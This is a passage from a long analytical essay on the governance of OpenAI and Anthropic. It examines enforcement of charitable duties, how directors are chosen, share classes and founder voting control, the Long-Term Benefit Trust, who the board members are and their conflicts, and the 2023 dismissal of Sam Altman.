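The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its charitable duties. Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. xAI's appeal to the same court that summer is part of a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

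Even a victory for Musk would have been an odd way for humanity to hold a board to account. He could afford a long lawsuit and could base his claim on an unusually large donation, but he also owned a rival that stood to gain if OpenAI lost. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the case a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Even if Musk was sincere, he may have been a poor stand-in for the public, because it would have had no say in what he asked for or whether he settled.

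### Beneficiary, consideration or neither

The directors of the OpenAI Foundation have a legal duty to humanity as a beneficiary, but in practice only the attorneys general of Delaware and California can be counted on to enforce it.

Humanity is a consideration for the directors of OpenAI Group. On safety and security, they may consider only the mission. On everything else, they can weigh the mission against shareholders' returns, and it will be very hard for anyone to prove that they did so badly. Delaware's statute also makes humanity a consideration for Anthropic's directors, but only shareholders can enforce this. At Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which are ordinary corporations, humanity is neither a beneficiary nor a consideration in its own right.

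The law gives most people few ways to hold an AI company's board accountable. OpenAI's annual report should give the public some reasons for what the company has done. Anyone who finds those reasons unconvincing can write to an attorney general, who may not agree.

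## Who chooses the directors

People who cannot sue a director might still have some hold over her if they gave her the job. The test of authorisation is whether they did. Applying it means tracing each appointment back to whoever made it, then to whoever appointed that person, and so on until the chain ends. American voters elect the president and senators who choose Supreme Court judges, so that chain ends with the voters after two steps. OpenAI's chain ends with the directors of a charity, who choose their own successors. Anthropic's ends partly with a group of trustees, who also choose their own successors, and partly with the company's seven co-founders.

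### One group of people on two boards

The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, so its directors fill vacancies on their own board. They also appoint every director of OpenAI Group and, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, can replace them at any time. An investor or a member of the public can ask the Foundation's board to remove a Group director, but can only complain to an attorney general about the Foundation's board itself.

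When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the Foundation had eight directors. All of them, including Sam Altman, also joined Group's board, except Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair. OpenAI says it arranged the boards this way to keep the mission and commercial success together and to avoid "fragmented governance". This makes some sense, because a charity's directors who never attended the company's meetings would know little about its plans, and might hear about a dangerous model only after the staff had decided what to do with it.

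But the overlap also means that the directors supervise themselves. They might vote as Group directors to cut the budget for safety testing, then have to decide as Foundation directors whether the people who cut it should keep their seats. Not for Private Gain warned in November 2025 that even conscientious directors would find it hard to keep the two roles separate. If they became loyal mainly to the company, it argued, the Foundation's power to hire and fire Group's directors would be effectively meaningless. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman.

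Under California's agreement with OpenAI, everyone who sits on both boards receives annual training meant to manage the problem. Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training, so an employee of the supervised company helps teach the supervisors their duties. Most of Group's directors must also be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. Group's board decides who meets that standard.

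OpenAI had until 28 October 2026 to name the second Foundation-only director it had promised the attorneys general. By early September it had added two board members, but Not for Private Gain noted that each had joined both the Foundation and Group boards. Later that month, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as a director and made him only a non-voting observer at Group.

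This satisfies the Delaware Department of Justice's announced condition that at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, stay off Group's board. The California Department of Justice agreement is worded slightly differently. It refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the chair, and OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation. On a strict reading, a sitting director should have given up a seat at Group, and nobody did. The difference may not matter much, since a newcomer could well be freer to question past decisions than someone who helped make them.

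The appointment did little to separate the boards. If nobody else has left since the restructuring, the Foundation now has eleven directors, and nine of them also sit on Group's board. The other two can ask awkward questions and record their dissent, but they need four more votes for a majority.

### What the safety committee can and cannot do

Kolter and Christiano have more influence on the Safety and Security Committee because it is small and both sit on it. Its power to demand safeguards or stop a release is strong for a board committee, but it is only a veto. The two states' terms do not let the committee choose a director, dismiss an executive or move money from sales to safety research.

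The committee also depends on the Foundation's board, which gave it its authority by resolution. California's agreement requires OpenAI to notify the attorney general before making any material change to that authority. He would have no explicit right to veto the change, but he could argue in court that it broke the agreement. The committee would therefore need the board's support to keep stopping releases, and most of the board's members also help run the business that makes them.

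### Why a 26% stake is not 26% of the control

The right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors comes from a separate class of shares, Class N, which only the Foundation holds. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. These stakes determine who gains when the company becomes more valuable. Microsoft's larger stake does not entitle it to appoint anyone, and the Foundation would still appoint the whole board if its own stake fell to 5%.

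Class N shares also give the Foundation a veto over a sale or a change of mission. Group needs the Foundation's approval to issue more Class N shares and, with some exceptions for acquisitions, to create other shares that can vote for directors. Investors therefore can't bargain for their own board seats unless the Foundation agrees.

The size of the Foundation's stake does matter for removing a director. Not for Private Gain found in Group's certificate of incorporation that shareholders can also dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote. Suppose investors want to remove a director who keeps voting to delay new models, and the Foundation votes its 26% to keep her. Her opponents need about 67% of the votes, so they must win nine in ten of the remaining 74%. They cannot do this without Microsoft, because the other shareholders together hold only 47%.

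Even if the other shareholders vote a director out, the Foundation chooses her replacement and may choose someone just as stubborn. They also can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. *Not for Private Gain* still argues that the power to remove directors weakens the Foundation's control, and this power will become easier to use as OpenAI issues new shares. If the Foundation's stake fell to 20%, for example, its opponents would need about 83% of the other shares instead of 90%.

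OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is harder to dismiss than he used to be. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his case against the company. Before the restructuring, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss Altman. The new bylaws require the votes of two-thirds of Group's directors who are not employees. If Group's board has nine members and Altman is the only employee among them, six of the other eight must agree, so any three can keep him in his job. The Foundation could replace Group directors who refused to dismiss him, but most of the people voting on that would be Group directors themselves.

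The Foundation's special rights may therefore protect the company's leaders as much as its mission. Not for Private Gain points out that if most Foundation directors were loyal mainly to the company, the rights would chiefly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering rights of this kind, possibly to fend off an unwanted takeover. It is unclear whether the rights would survive a public share offering, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner.

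### Anthropic's trustees

In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, arguing that public benefit status alone does not make directors directly accountable to others. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company on the trust's design as outside lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust gives experts in fields such as AI and ethics the power, phased in over time, to elect most of Anthropic's board.

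The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives their intended number as five. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors as a group, so a trustee who loses her colleagues' confidence can lose her place within a year. Neither the public nor any outside institution takes part in the vote. The trustees also cannot give the company orders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to do it, or remove those who were not.

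Before Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, its board had seven seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the trust elected four directors, holders of ordinary shares elected two, and holders of preferred shares, the kind start-ups usually sell to investors, elected one. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, held the two seats elected by ordinary shareholders.

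The trust lost its majority on the board in May 2026, when one of the directors it had chosen resigned. The rules had not changed, and the trust still had a majority on paper, but by 7 October the trustees had not replaced him. They had chosen three of the six sitting directors, and the shareholders had chosen the other three. The chief executive could break a tie if he had no conflict of interest.

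### The founders' share

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus for selling shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the company's ordinary stock into five classes and separates voting rights from financial rights.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the co-founders also own some | One per share on general matters | Yes |
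| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company belonging to the co-founders | 50.1% of all votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

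The single Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose first members are the seven co-founders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority of them decides how to vote the share. Four people can therefore settle any general shareholder vote. If every other investor backed a proposal that Anthropic publish more of its safety tests, four founders could defeat it by 50.1% to 49.9%. In practice the margin would be wider because the founders also hold voting Class A shares, and Financial Express lists more than 240 million for each of them.

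Anthropic warns investors about this arrangement. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the prospectus states that the special voting rights do not depend on how much of the company the founders own and will not shrink as it issues new shares. OpenAI's Class N shares also separate control from ownership, but they give control to a charity with a legal duty to its mission, while Anthropic's Class F share gives it to the company's founders, most of whom still run parts of the company.

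Public shareholders can vote on shareholder proposals and on the directors whom the trust does not elect, but they can win only if the founders agree with them or do not vote. Otherwise they can sell their shares or, if they own enough of them, sue over how the directors balance competing interests. Investors therefore have little power to change Anthropic's course, whether they want it to put profit first or think it is being reckless.

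### Counting to four

The trust elects a majority of the board and the founders decide who gets the other seats, but press reports describe a more complicated arrangement for the listed company's seven seats. The trust elects three directors, and shareholders elect another three, with the founders holding most of the shareholder votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must also consent, so the trust might not win every disagreement with the founders.

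On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic says only that Class T directors will form a majority. A majority of seven is at least four, so the press accounts fit this statement only if the seventh director counts as one of the trust's. Anthropic also says there that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors, which leaves room for an exception. If the press accounts are right, the trust's majority includes a director the founders can reject.

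Suppose the board must decide whether to hold back a new model for more tests, and each director sides with whoever elected her. The trust's three directors vote to hold it back, and the three elected by the founders' votes want to release it. The seventh director then decides, because neither side has a majority of four without her. Neither side can fill her seat with a firm ally, because the trust makes the nomination and the committee would object to an ally of the trust. They will probably settle on somebody both sides find acceptable, which may be a good way to find a fair-minded director but not one who will defy the founders.

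If they can't agree, the seat may stay empty and the vote would be three to three. A tied motion normally fails, so the model's release would depend largely on whether staff needed the board's permission or could go ahead unless the board stopped them. The tie-breaking rule that loops described would matter even more, because if the listed company keeps it, Dario Amodei could decide the result, and a committee controlled by the founders might gain by rejecting every nominee. Amodei presumably could not break a tie over his own dismissal, given the conflict of interest.

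Real directors are less predictable than this. The trust's appointees might think a delay was pointless, and the Amodeis might vote for one. Still, the arithmetic shows that whether the trust controls the board, as is commonly said, depends heavily on the terms for a single seat.

The founders also have a say in finding candidates. Nasdaq normally expects a company's nominating committee to be made up of independent directors, but it exempts companies in which one holder elects most of the board. According to a Reuters report on KSL, Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The power of an independent trust has thus allowed an executive to help choose directors. By contrast, California's agreement requires every member of OpenAI Group's nominating committee to be an independent director, though the Foundation makes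 the appointments.

### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic set up the trust, its lawyers said that a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. They presented this as a safeguard for stockholders in case the trustees acted badly. The size of that supermajority was not public. loops examined the certificate of incorporation in force in early October 2026 and found no power for stockholders to override the trust. To turn the trust's share into ordinary stock, the company needed the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of stockholders. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

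In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), however, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the listed company's founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This may be why Anthropic created Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes on only a few matters.

Employees are in some ways a better check than investors. Many joined the company because of its mission, and they may know more about its models than investors do. But they work for the founders, and many own shares whose value depends on the company's growth. If the trustees blocked a profitable model on safety grounds, the people who could overrule them would be those who had built the model and stood to gain from selling it.

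The founders' power may not last. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have left. According to KSL, when most of the founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving for three years. Seven seats would divide into groups of two, two and three, so even if the trust no longer elected anyone, a hostile buyer would need at least two annual elections to win four seats. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share passes to somebody who does not support its mission. The directors would still have to follow the public-benefit provisions of Anthropic's certificate, but the new holder could choose people who interpreted them loosely.

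### Who has the votes at other companies

No trust or charity chooses the directors of Meta, Alphabet or Microsoft. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the votes at Alphabet in the same way. xAI is now part of SpaceX, and The Straits Times notes that SpaceX's recent sale of shares to the public concentrated power with Elon Musk.

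A founder who controls a company alone can easily ignore other shareholders. Activist investors tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Founder LLC spreads control more widely, since one Anthropic founder must persuade at least three others. But the seven have worked together since they left OpenAI, and some have known each other for more than a decade, so they may not disagree often.

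Microsoft is the only one of these companies whose ordinary shareholders could replace the whole board against its leaders' wishes, because each share carries one vote and nobody owns a majority. In one respect, its board is connected to more of the public than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because the funds that own much of Microsoft manage the savings of millions of people. A teacher in Ohio whose pension fund holds Microsoft shares has a weak, indirect connection to the board. But voting power depends on how many shares someone owns, so people with no savings have no such connection, and fund managers are supposed to vote for their clients' returns rather than for humanity.

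### Should a guardian choose its own successors?

OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust are mission guardians, bodies that can override investors for the sake of a company's stated mission. The main argument for letting such a body choose its own members is that the alternatives defeat its purpose. If investors elected Anthropic's trustees, the trustees would have good reason to do what investors wanted, and the company might as well let investors elect the whole board. A trustee who owns no shares and faces no election can support a costly delay without risking her money or her seat. Many universities and charitable foundations choose their own trustees for similar reasons.

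This argument works better for Anthropic's trustees than for OpenAI's directors. The trustees are a separate group with no financial interest in the company, whereas most directors of OpenAI's Foundation also serve on the board they are supposed to supervise. But the Foundation has more power, because it can appoint all of Group's directors without asking OpenAI's founders or investors, while Anthropic's trust apparently cannot fill its decisive seat without the founders' approval.

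Independence from investors does not make directors answerable to the public, however. The trust makes some of Anthropic's directors accountable to trustees, but the trustees are accountable mainly to one another. If they gradually persuaded themselves that humanity's best hope was for Anthropic to move faster than everyone else, they could elect successors who agreed, and the public could not replace them. The founders and employees might be able to overrule the trustees, but they would have little reason to object to that particular mistake.

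Fortune (2026) reports a harsher criticism from a paper arguing that mission guardians can damage both investors and the mission. Its main example is the OpenAI board that tried to remove Altman in 2023. Altman is still there, but the directors and several leading researchers who were most concerned about safety have gone. The paper's author told Fortune that OpenAI's current guardians are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". One failed attempt is weak evidence about guardians in general, and it could equally show that the directors had too little power over staff and investors. But the point about constraint is sound, because guardians nobody can correct may do harm even when they mean well.

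Besides investors, Delaware's attorney general could provide that correction. She legally represents the Foundation's beneficiaries, so she would have been a natural choice to approve or reject new directors. But neither she nor California's attorney general obtained the right to nominate the second Foundation-only director or to reject OpenAI's choice.

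## Who the directors are

The public chose none of these directors, but a group can resemble the public without being elected by it. Courts choose jurors by lot, for example, and a jury usually resembles the public more than a panel of judges does. The descriptive test compares the people who govern OpenAI and Anthropic with the public in the same way.

Twenty-one people sit on the two OpenAI boards, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Most of them made their careers in business, and nearly all of them work in the United States.

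### The members in November 2026

OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors in June 2026, and the Foundation has since announced three more. Financial Express listed six Anthropic directors in November, one short of a full board. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees and one vacancy. The table assumes that nobody has left OpenAI's boards since September. Its column of outside posts is probably incomplete because it draws only on company announcements, filings and press profiles.

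| Person | Seat | Main career | Current outside posts | Senior government or military posts | Works mainly in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair of both boards) | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Software executive, former co-chief executive of Salesforce | Sierra (co-founder) | – | US |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Start-up investor, OpenAI's chief executive | – | – | US |
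| Adam D'Angelo | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Software executive | Quora (chief executive) | – | US |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Former head of the Gates Foundation, earlier a drug-company executive | – | – | US |
| Paul Nakasone | OpenAI Foundation and Group | US Army general | – | Director of the National Security Agency, head of US Cyber Command | US |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Infrastructure investor | Global Infrastructure Partners (chief executive), BlackRock | – | US |
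| Nicole Seligman | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Lawyer, former general counsel of Sony | – | – | US |
| David Vélez | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Banker | Nubank (chief executive) | – | Brazil |
| Robin Vince | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Banker | BNY (chairman and chief executive) | – | US |
| Zico Kolter | OpenAI Foundation only | AI researcher | Carnegie Mellon University | – | US |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI Foundation only | AI safety researcher | US Department of Commerce (adviser) | US AI Safety Institute and its successor | US |
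| Dario Amodei | Anthropic board | AI researcher, Anthropic's chief executive | – | – | US |
| Daniela Amodei (chair) | Anthropic board | Technology executive, Anthropic's president | – | – | US |
| Yasmin Razavi | Anthropic board | Venture capitalist | Spark Capital (general partner) | – | US |
| Reed Hastings | Anthropic board | Co-founder and former chief executive of Netflix | Boards of Bloomberg and a charter school network (as of 2025) | – | US |
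| Chris Liddell | Anthropic board | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | – | White House official under Trump | US |
| Vas Narasimhan | Anthropic board | Physician and drug-company executive | Novartis (chief executive) | – | Switzerland |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Trust | Head of health charities | Clinton Health Access Initiative (chief executive) | – | US |
| Richard Fontaine | Trust | Head of a national security think tank | Center for a New American Security (chief executive) | State Department and National Security Council staff | US |
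| Ben Bernanke | Trust | Economist and central banker | – | Chair of the Federal Reserve | US |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trust | Astrophysicist | Harvard University, JASON (scientists who advise the US government) | – | US |

Some directors have had careers in more than one field. The first number in each cell below counts each director only in the field they were best known for before joining the board. The number in brackets also counts them in any other field where they have held a senior full-time job.

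| Field | OpenAI Foundation (11) | OpenAI Group (9) | Anthropic's board (6) | Trust (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and finance | 7 (8) | 7 (8) | 5 (6) | 0 (0) |
| Government and military | 1 (2) | 1 (1) | 0 (1) | 1 (2) |
| AI research | 2 (2) | 0 (0) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Charity or civil society | 1 (2) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | 2 (2) |
| Other science | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (1) |
| *People in more than one field* | *2* | *1* | *2* | *1* |

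All the differences come from five people. Desmond-Hellmann ran a charitable foundation but was previously an executive at the drug company Genentech. Christiano is a researcher who founded a nonprofit and has worked for the government. Dario Amodei went from research to running a company, Liddell from corporate finance to the White House, and Fontaine from government to a think tank.

Business accounts for 12 of the 21 people on the first count and 14 on the second. If people with more than one career are counted as a separate group, business accounts for 11, so it has a majority under all three rules. At OpenAI Group, three of the seven business people would have to be reclassified before business fell below half.

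The number of people with government service depends more on the counting rule, ranging from two to five. Of the four trustees, one or two qualify, or three if Stubbs's advisory work counts. All of this service was for the United States.

### Where the AI expertise sits

No voting member of OpenAI Group's board made a career in AI research. Kolter and Christiano did, but they can only observe the board's meetings. They can help stop a release through the safety committee, but they cannot vote on the company's budget.

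Anthropic has the opposite arrangement. Its chief executive, an AI researcher, votes on the main board, but the board's committee on safety and risk consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, as KSL reports. Both have run or financed large companies in which mistakes can kill people, though neither could easily tell whether the staff had designed a test of an AI model badly.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that it intends its trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four current trustees cover the last three well, but none has worked mainly on AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Christiano, an AI safety specialist, was one of the first trustees in 2023 and now sits on the board of Anthropic's main competitor.

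### Who is missing

Nineteen of the 21 work mainly in the United States, and the other two run large companies in Brazil and Switzerland. Nobody works mainly in Africa or Asia, where most people live. Nobody is a trade union official, and the public didn't elect any of them to their seats. Four of the 21 are women, and all four trustees are men.

Several members know something about poorer countries. Ogunlesi grew up in Nigeria. Narasimhan worked on public health programmes in Gambia, Peru and India as a student. Shah's charity works on health care in poorer countries. Hastings has supported farmers in East Africa and subsidised internet access in Rwanda, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). But a donor who funds a farmers' programme usually meets the farmers as people who need help, and is less likely to hear what they think about a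 technology that nobody has offered them yet.

Suppose OpenAI Group's board is considering how hard to push software that answers customers' calls. Taylor co-founded a company that sells AI agents for customer service, so he can explain what the buyers want. Vélez and Vince run banks that receive such calls. Nobody on the board can describe from experience what happens to a family in Manila when the call centre closes. The directors might still think of that family, or staff might mention it in a briefing paper, but none of them would have a personal reason to raise the subject.

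### Two bankers and a safety researcher

In July 2026, OpenAI appointed two bank chief executives to both boards. David Vélez, a Colombian, founded the digital bank Nubank in 2013 after finding out how costly and complicated banking was in Brazil, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Robin Vince runs BNY, which looks after shares and bonds for investors. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, called the appointments the clearest sign yet from OpenAI's governance that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* reported that Vince would chair the audit committee, which oversees the accounts.

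Vince's seat at Group is easy to explain, because a company that plans to list its shares needs someone who can manage the listing. His seat at the Foundation is harder to explain, because the charity won't be listing shares. OpenAI could reply that the Foundation's main asset is its stake in Group, worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, and that a charity with so much invested in one company needs directors who understand finance. Still, the two appointments raised the share of business people on the Foundation's board, which is supposed to put the mission first, from five in eight to seven in ten.

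They also brought in Vélez, the only OpenAI director who works mainly in Latin America. Because of his career, he may know more than his colleagues about people whom established banks served badly, but he also has a reason to see them as a market.

Paul Christiano, appointed in September, is the hardest director to classify. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. A critic could object that he is a former employee supervising his old colleagues, but he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described the numbers as subjective.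 He added that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

Christiano has also kept a US government post as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced AI models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself there from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

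This recusal protects the government and OpenAI's competitors. Without it, he could help judge a rival's model while voting on the release of OpenAI's. But the recusal applies to his government work, and the Foundation announced no matching rule for his work as a director. If CAISI asked OpenAI to delay a model, he could vote on OpenAI's answer while advising the agency on other subjects. The announcement also leaves open whether a general safety standard for every developer counts as a matter "related to OpenAI". If it does, he would have to stay out of most of the agency's important work, but if it doesn't, he could help write rules for a company he governs.

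### A central banker and an astrophysicist

Anthropic's trust also gained two members in 2026. One of them, Ben Bernanke, joined in July. He led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, and Anthropic said his judgement would help it anticipate how advanced AI affects workforces and economies. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) noted that critics still questioned the trust's structure despite his appointment.

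Christopher Stubbs joined the board in October. He was on a team that discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which few physicists had expected, and later served as Harvard's dean of science. Daniela Amodei praised him for following the evidence when it contradicted prevailing opinion. He belongs to JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology.

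Both men have the qualities people look for in a guardian. They are distinguished, they have run complicated institutions, and neither seems to need Anthropic's approval. But they add expertise to the trust without making it more representative of the public. Bernanke can estimate how many clerks AI will put out of work, and may press Anthropic to do something about it, but he would do so as an economist rather than as a clerk. Stubbs, though, said he was joining partly as a grandfather, a role he shares with many people.

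### What the directors own

The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, but the directors they elect may. Financial Express lists the holdings from the company's prospectus. Hastings and Liddell were each due 9,410 shares, and Narasimhan had 176,050, most of them through a company he controls. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the offer price as $83 a share. At that price, Hastings's and Liddell's stakes were worth about $780,000 each, and Narasimhan's was worth $14.6 million. Dario Amodei kept about 237 million shares, counting options and stock awards, worth nearly $20 billion.

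If the board delayed a model and the share price fell by 10%, Hastings, a billionaire, would lose $78,000 and may not notice. Narasimhan would lose nearly $1.5 million. Amodei would lose about $2 billion, although he would still have nearly $18 billion. A stake this large could also make him more careful, since a serious accident might cost him far more than a delay would. Either way, it gives him a financial interest in the board's decision.

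Some directors have interests beyond their own holdings. Yasmin Razavi owns no Anthropic shares herself, but she is a partner at Spark Capital, whose funds do. A charitable fund that Hastings set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, though it made no commitment. He cannot take money back out of such a fund, so any gain would go to charity. He would still have a reason to want the shares to rise, if only because the charities would get more.

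OpenAI does not have to publish a similar list while it remains private, but its directors' outside jobs are easier to see. Ogunlesi invests in infrastructure, and OpenAI cited his experience of it as a reason for appointing him. If one of his funds offered to finance a data centre for OpenAI, he could recuse himself from the vote. Recusal works badly for strategy, because he could not leave the room every time the board discussed how fast to build data centres, a question that affects nearly everything OpenAI does.

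Sometimes a director can resolve a conflict of interest only by resigning. Anthropic's trust lost its board majority in May when Jay Kreps resigned. He had joined the board while running the data company Confluent, and loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest.

### From career to loyalty

Critics often treat a list of executives and officials like this one as proof that the board serves business and government. The inference has some basis, because people tend to choose directors they already trust, so a board made up mostly of executives is some evidence of whom its selectors favor. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that the trust was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He noted that Anthropic's founders had helped select the first trustees, which might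 protect the mission but also raised doubts about the trustees' independence.

A career also shapes what a person notices. Someone who has spent thirty years reading sales figures will see at once what a three-month delay costs, but may miss the harm it prevents if that appears only in a line of a technical appendix. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, made a related point to Stokel-Walker about the people who sit on both OpenAI boards: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

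The hope of a future job can matter as much as a past job. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was one of Anthropic's trustees until August 2026, when he left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company while he was a trustee. But a trustee who might later want a salary from the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, even without owning any of its shares. Requiring departing trustees to wait two years before taking such a job would remove most of the problem with few drawbacks.

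But the inference fails in many individual cases. D'Angelo was a Silicon Valley chief executive when he voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. President Franklin Roosevelt made Joseph Kennedy, a stock market speculator, the first chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Kennedy went after practices he knew from experience. Wealth and reputation can also free directors to oppose management. Hastings does not need his director's pay, and Bernanke would lose more by being associated with a scandal than by annoying Anthropic's founders.

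A business career can sometimes teach habits that a cautious board needs. Narasimhan's industry spends years on clinical trials before it may sell a new drug, and regulators often refuse permission at the end. A director used to that may find a six-month safety test less shocking than a software executive would. But Narasimhan may also want Anthropic's products for Novartis. He chaired the American drug industry's lobby group in 2023 and 2024, so he presumably also knows how companies fight regulation.

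Research on ordinary companies suggests that directors' backgrounds affect decisions, but not in a uniform way. In *Financial Expertise of Directors* (2008), Burak Güner, Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate tracked what happened when bankers joined the boards of large American companies. Companies borrowed more after commercial bankers arrived, and the extra money went mainly to companies with good credit but poor investment opportunities. Companies with investment bankers on the board issued more debt and made worse acquisitions. The study could not fully rule out that companies invited bankers because they already planned to borrow, but the pattern of lending fits the bankers' interests better than the shareholders'.

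Worker directors seem to have changed less than their supporters hoped. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared similar German companies founded before and after August 1994, when the law changed. Stock corporations founded before that date had to give a third of their supervisory board seats to workers' representatives, while smaller companies founded after it did not. They found no effect on wages, though companies with worker directors invested more in buildings and equipment.

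Neither study measured anything like a decision to release a dangerous AI model, but they give a reason to worry less about how many executives sit on a board and more about which of them run firms that could profit from its decisions. They also suggest that giving one seat at OpenAI or Anthropic to a union official or a farmer from Kenya might change what the directors discuss without changing how they vote. Even if such members held a third of the seats, the other directors could outvote them.

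## How investors, employees and suppliers influence a board

Investors, employees and suppliers can put pressure on an AI company's board even if they have no vote. The company needs researchers with rare skills, enormous amounts of computing power, and investors who will pay for both, and people who provide any of these can threaten to stop. Directors cannot prevent an engineer from quitting, for example, even if they can outvote a worker on the board.

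Investors, employees and suppliers may not need to say anything to influence a board. Suppose a board is considering holding back a model for six months but knows that investors will provide more money only if sales keep growing. The directors may drop the idea before anyone outside the boardroom hears of it. This kind of influence leaves few records, so the most useful evidence comes from cases in which a board acted anyway and the people it depended on fought back openly, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023.

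### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Few boards have had more formal freedom from investors than OpenAI's. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) notes that the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had no shareholders and that its directors had no duty to increase profits. A simple majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 but could not vote for any director. Two of the six directors at the time, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, ran the company. The others were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

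Witnesses in Elon Musk's lawsuit have since described what led to the dismissal. Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence against Altman (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* reported that former directors criticised Altman's lack of candour and his resistance to oversight. One of them, Shivon Zilis, spoke of the board's "extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with it. If she was right, the directors responsible for making AI benefit humanity had no say in the launch of OpenAI's most important product.

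The most serious allegation about safety came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports that she testified Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. When asked, she said she did not think he was telling the truth.

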